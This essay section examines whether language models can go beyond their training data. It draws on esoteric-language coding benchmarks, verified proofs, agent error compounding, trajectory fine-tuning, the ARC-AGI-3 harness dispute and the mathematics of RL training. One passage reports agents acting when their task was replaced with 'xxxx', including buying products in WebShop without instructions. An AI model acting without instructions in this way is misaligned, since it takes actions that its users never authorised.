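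The models solved problems only in the easiest tier, even with eight attempts per problem. Eight failures on a single problem rule out only success rates above about 31%. Across the 60 harder problems, however, each model had zero successes in 480 attempts in each language, which puts its average success rate below about 0.6%. Reinforcement learning that samples only a few attempts per problem would have almost no successes to reward on these problems.

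Examples can help more when the new language, unlike Brainfuck, resembles a familiar one. In a 2025 workshop paper, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra also argue that the kind of failure depends on how scarce a language is. In Brainfuck and Befunge, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before running. They conclude that a model first has to learn a language's syntax and only then struggles with its logic. Their repository counts don't fully fit the link to scarcity, because Befunge has fewer repositories than Whitespace but had the highest scores. The breakdown of failures also changed between versions. The project page,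 which describes the first version from March 2026, attributes most failures in Shakespeare to runtime errors.

### Results with tools

The scores were very different when models could use tools. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six coding agents the same problems for *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could edit files, keep notes and code from earlier problems, and run programs as often as it liked. It could submit each solution up to three times, and learned only how many hidden tests had passed.

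GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows problems solved out of 80, using the best prompting method for each language in the earlier study.

| Language | GPT-5.4, prompts only | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompts only | Kimi K2.5, agent |
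|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlambda | 1 | not tested | 0 | not tested |

The comparison for Kimi is less certain, because the June paper's settings list the identifier "kimi-k2-thinking", which may be an earlier model. The results also depend on the agents' setup, not only on the models. The first version of EsoLang-Bench also tested agents with tools, and the best reached only 13.8% in Brainfuck.

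Instead of writing Brainfuck or Befunge directly, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code, then debugged the Python. To add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed. A generator can name memory cells and reuse routines, while someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of these without help.

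Sharma and colleagues tested how much generators mattered by forbidding them. Without generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked almost as well as those written in Python, so the agents needed a familiar language, but not Python specifically.

The agents solved the problems despite limited training data because they could turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But writing the unfamiliar language directly remained hard, and an agent without a familiar language to fall back on would have solved far fewer problems. Even then, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, well above the 5 it solved with prompts alone, so running and testing code must have helped in other ways too.

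Telling weaker agents the strategy didn't help them much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice to build a generator. With a small library of helper code, taken mainly from Opus's sessions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 throughout. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently lacked the ability to build a generator more than the idea of building one, and a more successful model can also pass on working code.

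### Other explanations for the low scores

GPT-5.4 solved almost all of the problems when run as an agent, so the problems themselves can't have been too hard for it. But the languages may still be harder for anyone to write by hand, however much practice they have had. Sharma and Chopra respond that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on long-standing results in mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero. That comparison isn't quite fair, because several of those systems searched through many candidates with an automatic checker, which the prompts-only tests did not allow.

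The study also has no human baseline. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, but could run the interpreter while doing so. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the decisive experiment would be to invent languages of equal complexity and vary how much of each goes into a model's training data.

Output limits probably played a smaller part. Each response was limited to 32,000 tokens, which may be too few if the model reasons at length before writing a long Brainfuck program. Opus generated a 24,500-byte program for a simple addition, although shorter ones exist. A length limit doesn't explain failures on the easiest problems well, and it can't explain why so many short attempts in Whitespace failed to run.

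Failures in Whitespace might instead come from the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and could mangle the spaces and tabs. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers could reproduce a correct program exactly. This shows that the models could in principle write one, but not that they could do so easily. In practice the models often added English text or formatting marks, even when told not to.

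The zeros in Whitespace also seem to partly reflect the test itself. Sharma and Chopra describe an interpreter that rejects programs containing visible characters, yet they also say that the language ignores them. The worked examples they list from their prompts have the same names and numbers as three of the 80 problems. Copying those examples should have earned 3.8%, but every model scored zero in Whitespace even with the examples in its prompt. They say elsewhere that the examples did not reveal any solutions, so their account of the test is inconsistent. Whitespace was then the easiest of the four languages for most of the agents, which suggests that the earlier zeros came more from the difficulty of producing invisible characters in a single response than from the language's logic.

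The two papers are also inconsistent about what counts as valid code in the Shakespeare language. A sample program in the first contains the line "You are 72.", which the prompt in the second describes as invalid. The comparison between prompts and agents is therefore imperfect for that language.

Lack of tools explains most of the gap for GPT-5.4, but not for every model. Haiku could run an unlimited number of programs and still solved only 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. When Sharma and colleagues limited the number of test runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem, Opus improved as the limit rose, while Haiku barely changed. A tool helps only if the model can interpret the result and correct its program, and that skill may depend on its training data.

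Together, the two studies support a modest version of the first claim. Models often do worse on rare forms of easy tasks, and a model trained on a narrow set of puzzles may learn a rule that fits only that set. But a low score without tools doesn't mean the task is beyond the model, and neither study isolates scarce data as the cause in large models. Sharma and colleagues avoid calling the languages formally out of distribution because they can't inspect the training data.

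### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

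A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

Nobody had fully proved these conjectures before, so no training corpus could have contained the complete proofs. That rules out the claim that a model can solve a problem only if its training data contains the solution. Zhao and colleagues warn that chain of thought can produce "fluent nonsense", but these proofs can't be an example of that because a computer checked them.

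Reasoning tasks also show that a system can complete long chains of reasoning even if it makes small errors. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed a shorter version of the proof with 76,000 lines. If a system had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each line right and never corrected anything, the chance that every line was right would be less than one in 10^33. A system can write proofs this long if it checks and repairs its work along the way, much as the coding agents could debug programs that they had failed to write in one attempt.

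The proofs do not rule out weaker claims about training data. Number theory and analysis have large literatures, and a new proof may combine known techniques in a new way. A model can solve a famous open problem, where the subject is familiar and the solution is new, and still fail to sort numbers in Brainfuck, where the algorithm is familiar but the language is rare.

Famous successes also don't show how often models succeed. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study of an agent based on Google's Gemini. The agent worked through 700 conjectures listed as open and resolved 13, but for eight of those it found a solution that somebody had already published. Models have improved a great deal since then, but we still can't judge how reliably they solve new problems without knowing how many they tried.

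It is even harder to tell which stage of training was responsible. Pretraining supplies the mathematical literature, and mid-training can add more of it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to try different approaches and check its work. Agents can then attempt the problem many times, using Lean to check which steps are valid. People may also contribute. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

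The same proof could come from very different combinations of base model ability, reinforcement learning, tools and number of attempts. Suppose a base model would find a proof once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a thousand. The base model then has a 63% chance of finding the proof within a million attempts, and the trained model has the same chance within a thousand. In this case, reinforcement learning has cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of a thousand, but the base model could have found the proof too. If the base model's chance was practically zero, reinforcement learning did something more important. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to give both models the same tools and number of attempts, and compare how often each succeeds.

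## Evidence from agentic tasks

Training data probably covers agentic tasks less well than question answering, because people rarely publish the steps they took to get something done, and because an agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that appear in no record of expert work.

### Why records of action are scarce

Someone who repairs a broken server may post the three commands that fixed it. The post usually leaves out the commands that failed, the error messages that ruled out other causes, and the order in which the person checked things. An agent doing the same repair has to deal with all of these.

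*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes this gap for an open model with 560 billion parameters, built by the LongCat team at the Chinese technology company Meituan. Most real-world text is ordinary prose, and the report calls long sequences of reasoning and tool use "extremely scarce" in it. A model fresh from pretraining has therefore seen few such sequences, and it explores inefficiently when reinforcement learning begins. The team found especially few examples of planning in existing data, where planning means breaking a goal into parts, comparing options and choosing one.

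The web contains plenty of procedures. The LongCat team turned tutorials and similar text into synthetic agent records for mid-training, but it had to invent the tools, the calls to them and the conversation with the user. The model trained on these records had a higher pass@k on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, than one trained on the older mix. This result is consistent with the scarcity account but doesn't prove it, because the extra practice might have helped even if such records were common. The team also doesn't report how much agent-like text the web contains. Scarcity also varies by field. Programmers leave commit histories and build logs, as Singhal and colleagues found, but few people record how they reconciled accounts.

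### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell worked out how much loss the second problem can cause in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a learner copies an expert on a task of T steps, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to the total loss. In situations the expert visits, the learner chooses wrongly with probability at most ε. The demonstrations contain no other situations, so nothing limits its error rate elsewhere. In the worst case, one mistake takes the learner off the expert's path and it gets every later step wrong.

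The first mistake happens at step t with probability at most ε, and it then spoils at most T − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. Adding this up over all the steps gives

expected extra loss ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

A learner that always recovered at the next step would lose at most εT steps. With ε = 1% and T = 100, that is 1 step, while the worst-case bound is 50.5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the loss limit for the learner that recovers and roughly quadruples the worst-case bound.

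If errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of finishing 1,000 steps, so small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks.

The worst-case bound is often too pessimistic, because many environments let an agent recover from mistakes. A failed test helps a programmer locate the error, and the coding agents in the Brainfuck experiments repaired many broken programs. The bound also applies only to learners that copy demonstrations and never practise. On-policy training data includes the situations that follow the learner's own mistakes, which is a reason to use reinforcement learning for agents even where human records are plentiful.

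The figure of 37% assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by giving models both the plan and the facts, so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. To find out whether length alone was responsible, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the history shown to the model. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more of their earlier ones, and this was also true of larger models. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected. For the others, it was too optimistic to assume that errors were independent, because one error made the next more likely.

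### What agents learn from trajectories

Developers often deal with the shortage of records by training a weaker model on a stronger model's trajectories. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the weaker model learns what the tools do or only which action names to type. They renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing the tasks, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. Both versions kept a description of what each action did, so an agent that relied on the descriptions should have lost little performance.

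AgentLM-14B, a model fine-tuned on trajectories from the same benchmark, scored 61.2 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with the original action names, but only 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which lacked this fine-tuning, improved from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. The fine-tuned agents sometimes kept using the old action names. GPT-5-mini was an exception to this contrast, as its score also fell, from 36.2 to 1.25, when symbols replaced the names.

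AgentLM is based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned some newer models. The table shows these models' success rates in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5% → 30.5% | 7% → 10.5% | 5% → 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5% → 46% | 25% → 31.5% | 27% → 13% |
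| Qwen3 8B | 46% → 51% | 47% → 36.5% | 52% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.5% → 55% | 49% → 44% | 45% → 36% |

Fine-tuning improved every model's performance with the original names. When synonyms replaced those names, the Gemma models kept only a few points of their gains, and with symbols they kept none. Both Qwen models did worse under the new names than they had before fine-tuning. The damage was smaller in some other environments, such as BabyAI, a simple grid world where the fine-tuned Qwen3 8B did about as well with the new names as with the old ones. All of this fine-tuning trained the models to copy a teacher, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tools has the same effect.

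Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, changed the task description instead. They took situations from the middle of recorded episodes, replaced the task with "xxxx" and told the model it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 95% in WebShop and 37% in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments.

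Whether the model acted without instructions depended heavily on what it had just done. When the history in ALFWorld made the next step obvious, such as opening a cupboard after walking up to it, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when a choice was still open. Opening a cupboard without instructions is fairly harmless, and a person might do the same. Acting without instructions is harder to defend in WebShop, where the obvious next step can be to buy the product.

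Liu and colleagues suspected that training encourages this. In a recorded episode, the next action often follows from the previous ones, so a model can learn to predict it without using the task description. They fine-tuned seven smaller models on episodes with complete task descriptions and tracked attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token. Attention to the task description fell during training, while attention to the latest observation rose.

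Attention is indirect evidence, because later tokens can also carry information about the task, so the researchers replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A single run of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 4B, also ended with less attention to the task and more repetition of the wrong action, so practice with a verifier evidently doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

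Their remedy uses the ratio

ρ = L(response | another task) / L(response | original task)

where L is the model's average prediction loss on a recorded response. If the model ignores the task, both losses are the same and ρ is 1. Fine-tuning then includes a penalty whenever ρ drops below its starting value. On tasks unlike those in training, this raised the average success rate of Qwen3 8B from 42.5% to 47.6%, and that of Qwen3 14B from 47.1% to 52.6%. The gains are modest, but they came from the same kind of trajectories, which suggests that the way a model trains on agent data matters as well as the amount.

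### Games without instructions

WebShop and ALFWorld have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 original games with which the ARC Prize Foundation tried to avoid this problem. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, depending on the game. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two people could finish without having seen them before.

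The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful person finishes level l in h_l actions and the agent takes a_l, the agent's score for that level is

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, and if the agent finishes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is

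E = min( Σ_{l=1}^{k} l / Σ_{l=1}^{n} l , Σ_{l=1}^{k} l·S_l / Σ_{l=1}^{n} l )

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that finished the first three levels with twice as many actions as a human would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

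When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. The scoring formula is strict, but it doesn't explain scores this low. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial, and an agent that finished only that level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that scores then rose quickly, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the model solved five games that no earlier one had. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% in September, but by then ARC Prize and OpenAI had begun to disagree about the harness, the software that manages the model's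 memory and successive calls.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled its developers because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how ARC Prize's harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

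OpenAI reran the public games, but kept the reasoning between turns and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize replied that it uses one setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has good reason to be wary of harnesses. In its own tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A score like that partly measures what the researchers knew about the games. But letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no such knowledge, and the human players could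 keep their memories too.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's tests of the model in two setups when it came out. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises further results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The table combines these scores with the earlier ones.

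| Month (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | none given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | none given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | none given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

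The rise from 7.78% to 99.95% in two months therefore reflects both a better model and a different harness. Even the July scores may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether the tests had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already in Claude's interface.

### Memory or unfamiliarity?

The scores don't support the claim in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) that the harness alone deserves credit for the 99.9%. With ARC Prize's own harness, changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, an improvement that memory handling can't explain.

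The two causes can be compared by how much of the missing score each model recovered when the harness preserved its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 25 of 87 points, or 29%. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, recovering 36 of 37 points, or 96%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, which are easier, and ARC Prize tested Astra on private ones. Still, poor memory seems to have been a minor cause of failure for the weaker model and almost the only remaining cause for the stronger one.

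Extra reasoning could partly make up for lost memory. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, its score was above 98% at both settings. A model that loses its conclusions has to reach them again every turn, so more reasoning per turn helps.

No such comparison exists for the models that did worst, but records show how some of them played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

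Some of the mistakes seem to come from unfamiliarity. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. Better memory would not have corrected this error and might have made it more persistent. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It applied a version of that inference to the second level, where the error did harm, and never recovered.

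Other mistakes could have come from lost reasoning. In a game based on reflection, Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, then drifted off into rules that did not exist. GPT-5.5 noticed the reflection too, but kept reopening the question of what kind of game it was playing. A model that had to work out the game again each turn might well behave like this. (GPT-5.5's official runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize studied it in a special mode that drew out more explanation.)

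The two causes also overlap. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation unlike their training, much as renamed actions did for Gu and colleagues' agents. The low scores in July may partly reflect an unfamiliar interface as well as unfamiliar games. A good harness can greatly improve the same model's score. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, though such a system changes much more than memory.

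It is less clear why newer models do so much better at the games themselves. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Astra may have become better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or its developers may have trained it on many similar games, which would have made the benchmark less unfamiliar.

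The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on data resembling its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' numbering of colours, although the prompt did not mention it.

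Such training would also help explain why some models do well on the older puzzles and badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Acting in a game is harder than answering a puzzle, but developers have also had years to generate more of the grid puzzles, which have been public since 2019. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so training on imitations of the public games should help less on them. However, we can't tell from scores alone how much of this training any developer has done.

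## How reinforcement learning turns attempts into training data

The case for reinforcement learning as a source of training data depends on how each training step uses the model's attempts and how many of those attempts succeed.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a training run that used no demonstrations. At each step, the team had the model write 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts. A rule-based program checked the answers and the format. An update then made the better responses to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely. After 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

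The update uses a policy gradient. A policy is the model's probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. If r(x, y) is the score of a response, the average score is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

Nobody could list all the responses in this sum. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient of the expected score is the average of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own responses, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. Lambert explains that ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes a response more likely, and the score r(x, y) sets the size and sign of that change.

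Raw scores make this estimate noisy, and they give a success on an easy question the same weight as one on a hard question. Most methods therefore replace the score with an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the R1 team also used, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

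A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation of their scores. For pass/fail scores with a success rate p, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 16, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
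|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success among 15 failures gets as much weight as all the failures combined.

Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, because the score arrives only at the end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) identifies this as the root of the credit-assignment problem, in which the score doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame. When a solution fails, training makes its good steps less likely along with the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step, which worked better than scoring only the outcome but required another model to judge the steps.

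GRPO also trains on attempts that are slightly out of date. The R1 team generated 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 updates from them, so the model had already changed by the later updates. To correct for this, GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, which keeps individual updates small.

The same method works for agents. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, describes a system that computes one advantage for a whole trajectory of reasoning and tool use. The probability of a trajectory is

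P(trajectory) = Π_t π(action_t | history) × Π_t P(reply_t | history, action_t)

The second product comes from the environment and doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. Training changes how likely the model is to take each action, but doesn't directly teach it to predict the environment's replies.

### Filtering and retraining

A simpler approach is to keep the correct attempts and fine-tune the model on them. With scores of 1 and 0, the policy-gradient formula does almost the same thing, because every failed attempt drops out of the sum. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out this connection for their own method in *STaR*. Their model wrote out reasoning for many questions, and they fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then used the improved model to generate the next dataset.

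When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues also showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. With this method, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

Expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, inspired methods that train language models on their own successful attempts. It uses a slow search to find better actions than a network would choose by itself. The network learns to imitate those actions, which makes the next search stronger. For language models, repeated sampling and a verifier can replace the search.

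*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop, called ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. Fine-tuning the models on their own correct solutions in mathematics and programming, which the paper calls synthetic data, improved them more than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. According to the paper, ReST-EM differs from standard reinforcement learning mainly in that it generates a large dataset before each round of fine-tuning, instead of continually sampling from the latest version of the model.

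*DeepSeekMath* puts these methods into a single formula, in which they differ by the source of the responses and the weight on each one.

| Method | Source of the responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model before this training | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
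| GRPO | The current model | The advantage, which can be negative |

Rollouts are therefore synthetic training data even if nobody saves them. The R1 run without demonstrations generated about 5.3 million rollouts, and each was used in a single update. Deleting a rollout afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the model's parameters.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the more complicated weights help. Its simplest competitive method, RAFT++, trained only on correct attempts from recent versions of the model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 56.1% after RAFT++ and 56.3% after GRPO. A small Llama model reached 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its responses quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

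These results count against a claim in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes its argument as speculative. The post treats it as established that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successes works less well than reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement may come from which version of the model produced the attempts. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, training on filtered attempts from the current model worked about as well at first as training on filtered attempts from the starting model, but later worked clearly better. Xiong and colleagues also tested only small models on mathematics, so the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could be larger elsewhere.

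### Where new information enters

A model can learn from text it wrote itself because the verifier's judgement adds evidence from outside the model. When the model works on a mathematics problem without tools, its parameters and random sampling determine everything in the attempt, so the text itself contains no such evidence. The verifier's judgement determines which of the model's many responses training favours.

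Agents also get information from the environment's replies. A program's output may contradict the agent's expectations, and a search may return a page that was not in the agent's training data. If the agent reacts well and the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the reaction. The gradient has no terms for predicting the replies, so training strengthens the habit of looking up a fact more directly than it teaches the fact itself.

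Training on the model's own attempts also covers the situations that follow its mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then tries to restore it from a backup, the verifier's score shows whether the recovery worked.

### The limit set by the reference model

Many training recipes penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

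Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short derivation of the best possible policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(1 − Σ_y π(y | x)) and set the derivative for each response to zero:

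r(x, y) − β(log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + 1) − λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the same result for an agent's whole trajectory.

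The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. If the original probability is zero, it stays at zero however high the reward. With pass/fail scores, all correct responses have the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. A proof method that was nine times as common as another in the reference model is still nine times as common at the optimum. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model's distribution with the incorrect responses removed. Sampling the reference model and discarding the failures would give the same distribution, though this might take a very long time.

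The effect on the total success rate is easiest to see in terms of odds. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the optimal policy's success rate p* satisfies

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.1%, the success rate can rise only to 0.27% with a penalty of β = 1, but it can rise to 95.7% with β = 0.1.

In practice, neither zero probabilities nor the KL penalty restricts training much. Wu and colleagues noted that language models give some probability to every response the sampling rules allow. The R1 team set β to 0.001, which would make the factor e^1000, about 10^434. A factor that large would turn almost any positive probability into near certainty, though this is only a rough guide to their run because GRPO uses advantages instead of raw scores. *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describe recipes without a KL penalty,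 and the first two say that omitting it helps exploration.

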